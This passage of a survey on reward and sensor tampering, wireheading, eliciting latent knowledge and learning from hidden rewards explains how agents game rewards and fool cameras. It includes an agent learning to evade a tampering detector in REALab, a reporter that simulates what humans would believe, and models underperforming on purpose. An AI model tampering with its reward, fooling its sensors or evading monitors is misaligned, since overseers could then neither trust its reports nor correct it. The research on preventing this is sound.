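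Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by the relation between the observation and the features of the state that matter for the task, such as whether there is an apricot. Tampering pushes that relation outside the range the designers intended. Putting a photograph in front of a camera can therefore count as tampering, even though the camera itself is in one sense unchanged and still shows whatever is in front of it. Turning the camera to face another way normally keeps the relation within the intended range.

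They draw both problems as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions, through the things those actions affect, to the rewards. In simplified form the paths are

```
intended:                    action → state → reward
reward-function tampering:   action → reward function → reward
input tampering:             action → sensor relation → observation → reward
```

An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path in the diagram from an action to a reward. Such a path makes the motive possible but not certain. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward to every state would gain nothing by editing that function.

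Their running example is a grid where an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In the first version, two switches on the floor determine whether diamonds and rocks count as +1 or −1. At the start, rocks count as +1 and diamonds as −1, but visiting the user's square corrects the switches. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both switches to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. In the second version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and a special tile lets it stick a small picture of a diamond over one part of its lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts and walking to the goal area.

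Everitt and colleagues assume agents that are good at maximising reward, and they describe their subject as purely outer alignment in the 2019 sense.

### Judging plans by present values

Editing the reward function pays only if the agent expects the edited version to grade it. Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts ordinary reinforcement learners, which predict the reward they will receive, with what it calls observation-utility agents. These take the predicted outcome of a plan and run it through the utility function they have now. A plan to install a more generous function then has no special appeal, because the present function does the judging. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. With Θ for the settings of the reward function, R for the reward and S for the state, an agent planning at time k changes what it adds up:

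```
ordinary agent:          Σ R(S_t ; Θ_t)     settings in force at each later time t
present-values agent:    Σ R(S_t ; Θ_k)     settings in force now
```

This leaves open whether the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it has a reason to protect its current reward function. In the grid with the switches, such an agent leaves the switches alone but also avoids the user, so it keeps collecting rocks. A second version plans as though its current reward function will always guide it. It neither touches the switches nor avoids the user, so people can correct it.

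The second version has no motive to tamper only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores states of the world without regard to later reward functions. The first assumption could easily fail. For instance, if other agents can read the reward function, changing it might be a good way to persuade them to cooperate.

An observation-utility agent judges plans by its present utility function, but it can still fool its own camera. If the function recognises finished bridges in video, the agent can play a video of a bridge to the camera, and this plan will still score highly. Demski also describes a harder version of the wireheading problem, in which the utility function refers to how much a human likes the plan and the agent may be able to change what the human likes. One response is to have people approve individual actions instead of having the agent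 plan for approval overall.

### Reward that the agent can pick up and carry

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world, built at DeepMind, that has no protected reward channel. A register made of two blocks stores the reward as the distance between them along one axis. A program sets the reward by positioning one block relative to the other, called the base block, and the agent reads the distance. If the agent moves the first block, it corrupts the next reading. Moving the base block corrupts all later readings as well, because the program keeps placing the first block relative to the base block's original position.

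In the main task of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent gathers small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers trained several agents on this task and counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed by more than 10 from the value the program had written.

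| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent goes straight to the blocks and carries them off, ignoring the apples. The 6% for the agent with a protected reward is a useful baseline, since that agent has nothing to gain from the blocks and presumably disturbs them only occasionally.

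Uesato and colleagues trained a detector network on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour, then used its detections to penalise the agent and end episodes. In recordings of an ordinary agent it hadn't been trained on, the network detected every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Demski argues that we should expect such failures because designers can't list every trick in advance, and the agent keeps learning after the list is fixed.

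The approval agents receive a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, and they maximise only the next score. They therefore don't seek out blocks, but they grab one when gathering apples brings them next to it. Decoupled approval removes that incentive as well. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and requests approval for the other, and training uses that approval to adjust only the probability of the action it asked about.

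Suppose the approver gives +1 to picking up an apple and −1 to grabbing a block, and that grabbing the block adds 50 to the next number the register shows. An ordinary approval agent gets 49 for grabbing and 1 for the apple. Now suppose a decoupled agent is equally likely to perform either action, whichever one it asks about. When it asks about the apple, the register shows 1 or 51, depending on which action it performed, for an average of 26. When it asks about grabbing, the average is 24. The corruption adds 25 to both averages, so the apple stays two points ahead and training favours picking it up.

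Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering shifts all answers by the same amount. The argument would fail if the agent could raise only the answers to questions about grabbing. The approver also has to know which actions lead to good results. In the experiment, the approver was a network trained with protected rewards, so it was much better informed than most human supervisors would be. For most agents, the figures come from two training runs, and the tampering rate for ordinary agents varied by 20% between runs.

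A photograph in front of the camera could easily break the first condition. An approver who sees only the doctored image may approve of exactly the actions that keep the photograph there. The error would then depend on the question.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then works out how likely the various hidden histories z are, given its own history h, and averages their utilities:

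```
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),   summed over all z
```

Hibbard points out that people often judge a situation by what they believe about the world rather than by what they see. Someone who believes the dogs are asleep in the kitchen is content about the dogs without seeing them, and wouldn't be reassured by a film of sleeping dogs.

In Hibbard's worked example, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables that normally repeat a seven-step cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent has two sensors, each showing one variable, and it can overwrite both with values it chooses. It earns 1 for correctly guessing the third variable and 0 otherwise. That variable always copies what the first sensor showed one step earlier, so an agent that doesn't overwrite its sensors can guess right every time. If it overwrites them for one step, its next guess is right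 99% of the time, and its accuracy falls towards 50% the longer it continues, so the agent leaves its sensors alone.

In Hibbard's example, accurate observation is useful because the world is partly random. Hibbard admits that in a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would no longer need its sensors. He also supports the argument with an example rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

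Everitt and colleagues generalise this to reward functions that take the agent's beliefs as input, and identify two conditions. The first is that the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets. The second concerns what the model represents. If the model is trained only to predict future camera images, training encourages it to track real diamonds only if they can affect some future image. In the grid with the doctored lens, the diamonds can affect future images, because trying to add a fifth picture makes all the pictures fall off.

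In principle, a reward function could also use the complete record of actions and observations, and reward only the exact sequence that completes the task. In the diamond grid, that sequence would be one step up, some steps to the right, and then stopping. But anyone who knew the sequence could program it directly.

Everitt and Hutter's objection to Hibbard's scheme is that somebody has to write the utility function by hand, in terms of internal states that may be as opaque as those of a neural network. In their alternative, value reinforcement learning, the agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two sets of beliefs. B contains its predictions of what the sensor will show in each state. C assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions, and so also implies what an undisturbed sensor should show. The agent may take an action only if, in every state s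 that might follow,

```
B(r | s) = C(r | s)   for every reward r
```

Without this rule, treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent sensor tampering. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. Both functions assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and make its sensor always report 1. In a lost position, a reward of 1 fits only the second function, so the agent would become certain that losing is good, and it therefore values the plan at 1. The rule forbids this plan because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

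Everitt and Hutter prove that under the rule, the agent values actions by the states they lead to and gains nothing by making the evidence look better. They also ran a toy test with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the agent bound by the rule could choose only states with a working sensor.

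The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that sensors don't fail by accident and that B and C agree wherever the sensor works. Designers might arrange this agreement by calibrating on a few states they know to be uncorrupted. The proof also assumes that the judge sees the true state. If the judge relies on the camera instead, a photograph corrupts the inner reward itself, and the rule compares two sets of beliefs that may both be wrong in the same way.

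### Which part of the model is the apricot?

All these proposals except judging by present values require the agent to have an internal representation of the intended object. Hibbard's agent starts with a specification, such as a person's name, description and photographs, and looks for a matching structure in the model it has learned. In the worked example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard assumes that a matching procedure will exist for people and objects. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

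Designers could instead teach the match by example. Demski imagines a system that learns a model of the world just by predicting, and separately learns to classify states of that model as bridge-building or not. This is better than classifying images because when the agent finds a new way to fool its camera, the classifier can reject the plan for not involving a physical bridge.

But people labelled the training examples, so the hypothesis that bridge-building means "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the data at least as well as the intended one, and better if the labellers made any mistakes. More examples of fake bridges won't help, because each new label fits the bad hypothesis too. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify invented worlds in which nobody is evaluating bridges. To do this, people would need an explanation of the system's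 model that they could understand, which is a large problem in itself.

Arbital outlines a related plan. During an initial phase in which the AI can't interfere with its signals, it would be trained to identify the hidden cause of its reward, such as the apricot. The agent would then have to keep pursuing that cause as its range of actions grew. An easier option is to penalise fake successes for a while, then switch the penalty off and see whether the agent still avoids them. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments there that this may only teach an agent not to interfere with its own signals. If somebody else started pressing the reward button, an agent that had identified the apricot would be more likely to keep pursuing apricots.

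Even a correct match can fail when the model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to the old atoms, so its goal is no longer well defined. Goals defined on observations don't have this problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same, but de Blanc rejects them because they lead to the delusion box.

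De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and then applying the old utility function. The best translation is the one that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. A computer search matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior ones, so the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

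Demski's classifier could avoid the translation by relearning from the original examples each time the model changes, but relearning would also bring back the bad hypothesis about labels. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with belief-based rewards may have a reason to keep its model from changing if it foresees that a new model would lead it to pursue something else.

### The diamond in the vault

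If nobody can find where the model represents the apricot, perhaps the model can be trained to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI picks the actions whose video it expects people to rate highest. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

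The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict that picture correctly. So the designers add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two reporters would do equally well in this training, and they correspond to the two policies for describing Alice's thoughts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the "direct translator" looks up the diamond's location and reports that the diamond is in a thief's bag. The "human simulator" reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the predicted video would conclude that. If the people who wrote the training answers made even one mistake, the simulator fits those answers better, just as Demski's bad hypothesis would.

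The designers could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable planner might defeat every camera. They look for a method that works even in the worst case. Their analysis assumes that the predictor reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, which no real system does. They argue that a method that fails in this tidy case can't be trusted in a messier one.

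In December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues gave a precise reason for the difficulty with an impossibility theorem. They also point out that giving people every sensor feed may not be enough. A drone can send its operator the same laser measurements it uses, but the operator still won't be able to read the shapes of objects from the raw points.

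*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls for better benchmarks, better detection techniques, and experiments that train a policy and measure success more directly. Such experiments matter because a detector can work well on recordings but fail once an agent trains against it, as happened in REALab.

Much of the later work on latent knowledge uses language models that researchers have given something to hide. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models whose behaviour depends on a cue in the context. In 2025 Cywiński and colleagues implanted a secret in a model and compared methods that extract it through prompts with methods that read the model's internal activity. By 2026 Casademunt and colleagues had argued for tests on censored language models, where the withheld knowledge is real rather than implanted. Also in 2026, Ryd and colleagues recovered almost all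 the hidden ability of models that underperformed on purpose, using a weaker model first to supply worked examples and then as a judge.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains the model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and then asks at deployment for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This could work if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to a perfect one. But it could also extrapolate to an evaluator slightly harder to fool than the best one in training, and the training data can't rule that out.

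*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) surveys the experiments on hidden knowledge and finds that researchers tested their techniques on models that had not been built to resist them. Their successes are therefore weak evidence that the techniques would work on a planner like the one in the vault, whose training would favour answers that left out the tampering.

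## Learning a goal when the reward is never shown

The agents described so far all had some reward to learn from, even if it came from a stuck sensor or a misled judge, but many goals don't provide one. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually can't see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

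How well an agent can learn such a goal depends on how thoroughly the reward is hidden. A game-playing agent may get its score at every step, while a kitchen robot may get a reward only when somebody takes the time to check the plate. If the plate is in a cupboard that nobody can open or examine in any other way, the robot cannot find out whether it is doing its job. Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible in this last case. Most other work in this area is about rewards that an agent can sometimes see, often only by giving something up.

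### Two worlds with the same observations

Kosoy's example has a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, a₊ and a₋. It knows these rewards but not which of two worlds it is in.

| Action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₊ | leads to the good state | leads to the bad state |
| a₋ | leads to the bad state | leads to the good state |

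The agent receives the same observation whatever it does. No mistake is permanent, since one correct action always leads to the good state. But the agent should always choose a₊ in World 1 and always a₋ in World 2, and after a million steps it is as uncertain about which world it is in as it was at the start.

The standard measure of this kind of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the beginning. If the two worlds are equally likely and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expected returns are

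```
any policy:        1/2 × 1/(1 − γ)     = 5
informed agent:    1/2 + γ/(1 − γ)     = 9.5
```

Suppose we replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed. That value is 1/2 at every step, so every policy becomes optimal and the regret is zero, although each policy's expected return is unchanged. Kosoy rejects this way of measuring regret because it compares the agent with a strange reference agent, which knows how the world works but has to ignore that knowledge when it adds up its rewards.

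The example may look contrived, and Kosoy more or less agrees. Caring about the difference between these two states is like caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no observable difference. Alice's goal is more reasonable, because somebody could check on the people she wants to help.

### A reward that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy fixes this by letting rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. Two states count as the same "instrumental state" if, whatever policy the agent follows from then on, both would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. The good and bad states in the example are therefore the same instrumental state and must get the same reward.

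An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state, and it must be affine and continuous. Affine means that if a state behaves exactly like a 30% chance of one state and a 70% chance of another, its reward is 0.3 times the first state's reward plus 0.7 times the second's. Otherwise the reward would depend on a distinction that no experiment could detect. Continuous means, roughly, that differences between states that would take a very long time to show up can change the reward only slightly.

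Kosoy also defines instrumental reward in terms of an experiment. The agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and a fixed rule turns the record of actions and observations into a score. The reward of a state is the average score of the experiment when it starts in that state. Kosoy proves that the two definitions describe the same reward functions. So for any instrumental reward, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average, although a single score can be far from the true reward.

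The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, and the experiment may then destroy that state. Kosoy imagines an AI that wants paperclips and has access to a closed box of scrap metal. Levers on the outside control machinery that bends the metal, and mice run around inside causing damage. The AI can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin whatever it has made. The AI has to learn from occasional looks and then keep the shutter closed most of the time, when it can't see its paperclips.

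An instrumental reward can distinguish situations that a reward on single camera images can't. A real apricot and a photograph of one may produce the same image, but if the robot reached for the plate, it would find fruit only in the first case. An instrumental reward can value the two states differently even when the robot doesn't reach. It can't distinguish a real apricot from a fake that would pass every test the robot could perform, and someone still has to choose the experiment and the scoring rule.

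The reward is defined by observable consequences, so it also keeps its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world. This avoids the ontological crises that de Blanc described. Designers who start with a reward written for one model would still have to extend it to other models. Kosoy suggests looking for the simplest extension but leaves the details to future work.

A reward can be hidden even when the agent sees the whole state. Kosoy's example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see each ball's position and metal. It doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell which arrangement earns the reward, but it can find out with an experiment.

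For problems of this type, Kosoy proves a bound on regret. The agent alternates between ordinary work and interludes in which it runs the experiment. As γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future, its average regret per step is at most about

```
C · ∛[ (τ + t_est) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]
```

C is a constant, and t_est is the longest time the experiment is expected to take. The bias span τ measures how much an agent can lose in the long run by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. D₁ and D₂ are two measures of how varied the candidate reward functions are. The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient agent loses almost nothing per step. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps N that matter to the agent, and ignore the logarithm, its total regret grows as N^(2/3). With a visible reward, the corresponding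 bound grows as N^(1/2). Kosoy adds that a smaller term, which depends on how complicated the environment's dynamics could be, may still matter in practice.

The bound also assumes that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes, or "traps". This excludes the agent's own destruction, which causes a second difficulty. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by blocking a bullet with its body. If all observations after its destruction are blank, every such future is the same instrumental state, so the robot's reward is the same whether or not the client survives. Kosoy thinks an outside advisor who knows about the traps could probably help with this, but doesn't prove it.

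### Paying to see the reward

Kosoy's experiments can be long and disturb the world. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a simpler case. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the reward at a fixed query cost c. It earns the reward either way. For example, the patients' outcomes in a clinical trial matter whether or not anyone pays for the tests that measure them.

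Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and another pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability. Looking at a payout costs 2. An agent that never looks earns 0.5 per step on average. If it looks at the second machine's payout once, it learns which machine is better and earns an average of 0.75 per step from then on. Looking is worthwhile if more than eight steps remain afterward.

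An optimistic agent, which always picks whatever might turn out best, never queries, because any action with a query is worse by exactly c than the same action without one. Agents that consider only the value of the next query tend to stop querying too early when rewards are noisy, because a single result rarely changes which machine looks best. Krueger and colleagues argue that the optimal strategy is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making at the next step either, when the agent knows no more and has less time to use the answer.

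The query cost makes worst-case regret grow faster. In an ordinary slot machine problem, two machines with nearly equal payouts are hard to tell apart, but playing the worse one loses very little. With a query cost, each observation costs c however close the payouts are. The worst-case regret over n steps therefore grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2), the same exponents as in Kosoy's analysis. For a million steps, these are 10,000 and 1,000, before any constants.

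Computing the exact value of a query is impractical, so Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change its estimate of which machine is best, and queries only if their total cost is small compared with the regret it expects from committing now. This rule never quite beat the best alternative in their tests, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

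An agent that moves through an environment can also save money by not asking about states it can't avoid. For example, the opening position in chess occurs in every game, so knowing its reward can't improve any decision. In small preliminary tests, algorithms that estimated the value of knowing each reward did better in an environment shaped like a long Y, where only the two states at the far end were worth a query. The same algorithms queried too much on a simple chain of states. When queries were expensive, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain, probably because its prior beliefs about rewards were optimistic.

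In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) relate the problem to a standard framework that treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so giving up some reward for information becomes one more action. They also describe an environment where the path forks early and the agent should query the reward everywhere, because all the rewards affect the value of the first choice.

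### When the owner isn't home

A household robot can't always get feedback in exchange for a fixed penalty, because its owner may be out or a sensor may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that spills water while its owner is away. Nobody tells the robot that the spill was bad, and the floor may be dry before the owner gets back, but the robot should still understand that it was bad.

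This formulation divides the problem into two processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment generates a reward at every step. The monitor then shows the agent either a number or a blank, written ⊥. The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is home, and the agent may be able to influence it. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of all the environment's rewards, including the ones it doesn't see, plus any rewards or penalties from the monitoring itself.

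An agent that treats an unseen reward as 0 can make serious mistakes. In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1, a total of 0. A round trip between A and B earns −10 and +2. If the agent asks for monitoring only on the +2 leg, it counts the −10 as 0, so the trip appears to earn 2. The agent then shuttles between A and B, losing 8 each time.

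Parisi and colleagues compared five learning methods on a small grid where the goal gives a reward of 1, some cells give a penalty of 10, and monitoring adds a penalty of 0.2 per step. In one version, the agent can request monitoring at any step, while in another it has to turn the monitor on and off with a button. Over 100 runs, each method consistently arrived at the same behaviour.

| Treatment of unseen rewards | Monitoring on request | Monitoring by button | Typical fault |
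|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | fails | fails | walks over penalty cells |
| Skip the update | fails | fails | always requests monitoring, or moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Learn task and monitoring values separately, then add them | optimal | fails | walks into a wall in one corner |
| Learn them separately, but choose the task action first | optimal | fails | leaves the monitor on |
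| Fill in the blanks with a learned reward model | optimal | optimal | none |

The reward model is a table of the average reward the agent has seen for each action in each environment state, regardless of the state of the monitor. If the robot gets a penalty for spilling water while its owner is watching, the table gives the same penalty for spilling water in an empty house. The designers built in the assumption that supervision doesn't affect what is good. The rewards alone would fit "don't spill water" and "don't spill water when the owner is home" equally well.

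The table method provably converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. It must be able to see each reward in at least some circumstances. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or a blank. Sensor tampering breaks the truthfulness condition. When the apricot robot holds up a photograph, it gets a reward of 1 instead of a blank, and the table would store 1 as the true reward for holding up a photograph.

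Even with a truthful monitor, the agent has to act to observe the rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to give high rewards, so it takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pressed the button, it doesn't see the reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and takes the small coin again.

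Their solution separates exploration from expected reward. When exploring, the agent heads for the state-action pair it has tried least often, so it eventually presses the button. They prove that this leads to an optimal policy under conditions like those above. In tests with several environments and monitors, their strategy was the only one of six to find the best policy in the great majority of runs in every case.

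An agent may be unable to observe some rewards, however much it explores. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that even one such reward can make it impossible to guarantee an optimal policy. Their agent spends some episodes trying to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe what it gets there. It takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure, because that is the best policy in the worst case.

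They prove an upper limit on the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of this cautious standard. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times larger when ρ is 5% than when it is 100%. In a test with 5% visibility, the agent learned slowly but found the cautious policy. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the method outperformed the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and matched it on the other five.

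All these agents use tables, which contain nothing about situations the agent hasn't encountered. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) replace the tables with neural networks. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a grid with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. It gets 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, and it loses 0.2 whenever it asks to see its reward. With a learned reward model, the robot soon stopped asking and watered the plants well. A robot that counted unseen rewards as 0 kept asking all the time.

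The networks also reached nearly optimal behaviour in some environments that are formally unsolvable, meaning that no single policy is optimal for every reward function that fits everything the agent could ever see. They did this by generalising from monitored states to unmonitored ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that agents sometimes extrapolate rewards incorrectly this way and then behave badly. To prevent this, they train several reward models and optimise the policy for the ones under which it does worst, which makes the agent cautious where the reward is uncertain.

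### A policy that runs without its reward

Jan Leike treats this kind of wrong guess as central to inner alignment. *What is inner alignment?* (2022) describes a policy that trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Such a policy would ordinarily receive rewards as it went along, but Leike's receives only observations. The training process adds up the rewards at the end and uses the total to adjust the network, and after training there are no rewards.

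To do better on its second attempt, the policy must infer from its observations how well the first one went. Training therefore favours networks that contain an estimate of the reward function, though this estimate may be hard to find or interpret. It is the implicit reward function that Leike compares with the desired one when defining inner misalignment.

Leike's simplest example is a set of slot machines that return observations instead of payouts. Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and only x₂ matters:

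```
true reward:         f(x₁, x₂) = x₂
learned estimate:    g(x₁, x₂) = 0.6·x₁ + 0.4·x₂
```

In training, x₁ always equals x₂, so the estimate is perfect. A machine that returns (0.7, 0.7), for example, has a true reward of 0.7 and an estimated reward of 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7. Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit just as well.

After training, the agent meets one machine that returns (1, 0) and another that returns (0, 1). It estimates their rewards at 0.6 and 0.4, so it picks the first and earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned from the second. More practice doesn't help, because the agent never sees the reward. An agent that picked machines at random would earn 0.5 on average, so this agent does worse because it can compare the machines and keep choosing the one it rates higher.

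Leike concedes that it is in a way unreasonable to expect a policy to know which generalisation its designers intended. The same applies to the agent in a maze experiment Leike cites, which was trained to reach yellow gems and later preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The concern is that such a policy can misgeneralise its goal.

Language models may face the same problem when users describe a task by giving a few examples in the prompt. The examples work like earlier attempts at the task, and the model has to infer from them what counts as success. Using reinforcement learning to make a model better at this may also make it better at planning towards a goal it has misunderstood. Leike also gives the example of a model that learns to play new board games from written rules. If players describe a game in an unfamiliar way, such as in another language, the model may get the winning condition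 wrong and play very well towards the wrong result.

### Retraining with a reward that people trust

Leike thinks simple techniques can deal with this problem. If developers have a reward function they trust in the new tasks, they can retrain the policy on them. In the slot machine example, one result would be enough. Training has already established that the two weights add up to 1, and a reward of 0 for the machine that returns (1, 0) shows that the weight on x₁ is 0.

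Leike describes this as reducing inner alignment to problems that developers already have to solve for outer alignment. They need reliable ways to evaluate the policy's behavior and to detect when the tasks have changed, so that they know when to stop relying on the old policy and reward. Where mistakes could be serious, the policy also has to avoid unsafe states until developers have retrained it.

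The apricot robot is a harder test because its reward comes from a camera image. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a scale under the plate registers the weight of an apricot, and x₂ is 1 when the image-checking program reports an apricot on the plate. The reward is x₂. In training, the plate was either empty or held a real apricot in clear view, so x₁ and x₂ always agreed and the robot learned the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights. In a new kitchen, it can either serve an apricot while the lens is covered or hold a photograph of one up to the camera.

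| Option | Scale, x₁ | Image and reward, x₂ | Estimate before retraining | Estimate after retraining | Designers satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real apricot, lens covered | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |
| Photograph, empty plate | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | no |

Before retraining, the robot serves the apricot. Its estimate differs from the training reward but happens to lead to what the designers want. Retraining on x₂ removes the difference, and the robot switches to the photograph. A person who sees only the same images wouldn't grade them any better than the program.

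This doesn't refute Leike's proposal, which requires a reward that developers can trust in the new situation, and nobody should trust x₂ in this kitchen. But the reduction depends on developers being able to tell when their reward has stopped working, and detecting unfamiliar situations may not be enough. If the camera is the only sensor, the photograph produces an image just like the ones in training, so a detector that examines images would find nothing unusual. The scale helps because its reading has never disagreed with the camera before, but a robot that learned to press down on the plate could remove that disagreement.

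The designers might do better to have somebody pick up the fruit in a small share of runs and retrain on the results. This reward would depend on the state of the plate instead of the image, and it would be costly to observe, like the rewards Krueger and colleagues study. The approach works only if such a check exists. In Kosoy's two worlds there is no such check, so there would be nothing to retrain on.

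The designers also couldn't follow the rule of giving rewards for a while and then stopping, because that rule assumes the rewards never change. Leike points out that a policy can change its own tasks. A board-game program that insults people may drive many of them away, and the users who remain may prefer different games, with winning conditions that the program misunderstands. If developers use a reward model trained on human feedback, they have to update it faster than such changes happen. Leike notes that in earlier experiments with Atari games, agents learned to exploit a reward model when researchers stopped updating it. In the kitchen, somebody therefore has to keep picking up the fruit for as long as the robot is in use.

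## How reward events become learned values

When somebody picks up the apricot and finds that it is real, a number goes into the training program, which then changes the robot's network. The robot never receives the number. In the most widely used family of training methods, one equation describes how the number affects the network. Much of the disagreement about what trained agents will end up wanting is about how to interpret that equation.

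### One step of training

A neural network contains features, internal signals that respond to things like edges, colours and textures. It also contains weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each feature pushes towards each action. Policy-gradient methods let the agent act, collect the reward, and then change the weights so that the action becomes more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. For a robot arm that can only move left or right, a very small policy could be

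```
P(right) = σ(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂)
```

Here x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and σ again turns a number into a probability. If the arm moves right and the reward is r, the update is

```
change in wᵢ = α · r · (1 − P(right)) · xᵢ
```

where α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

Suppose an apricot lies on the right. One feature responds to its fuzzy skin with a strength of 1, and another responds to its orange colour with a strength of 2. Both weights start at 0, so P(right) is 0.5. The arm happens to move right, the apricot ends up on the plate, and the reward is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise by

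```
skin:     0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
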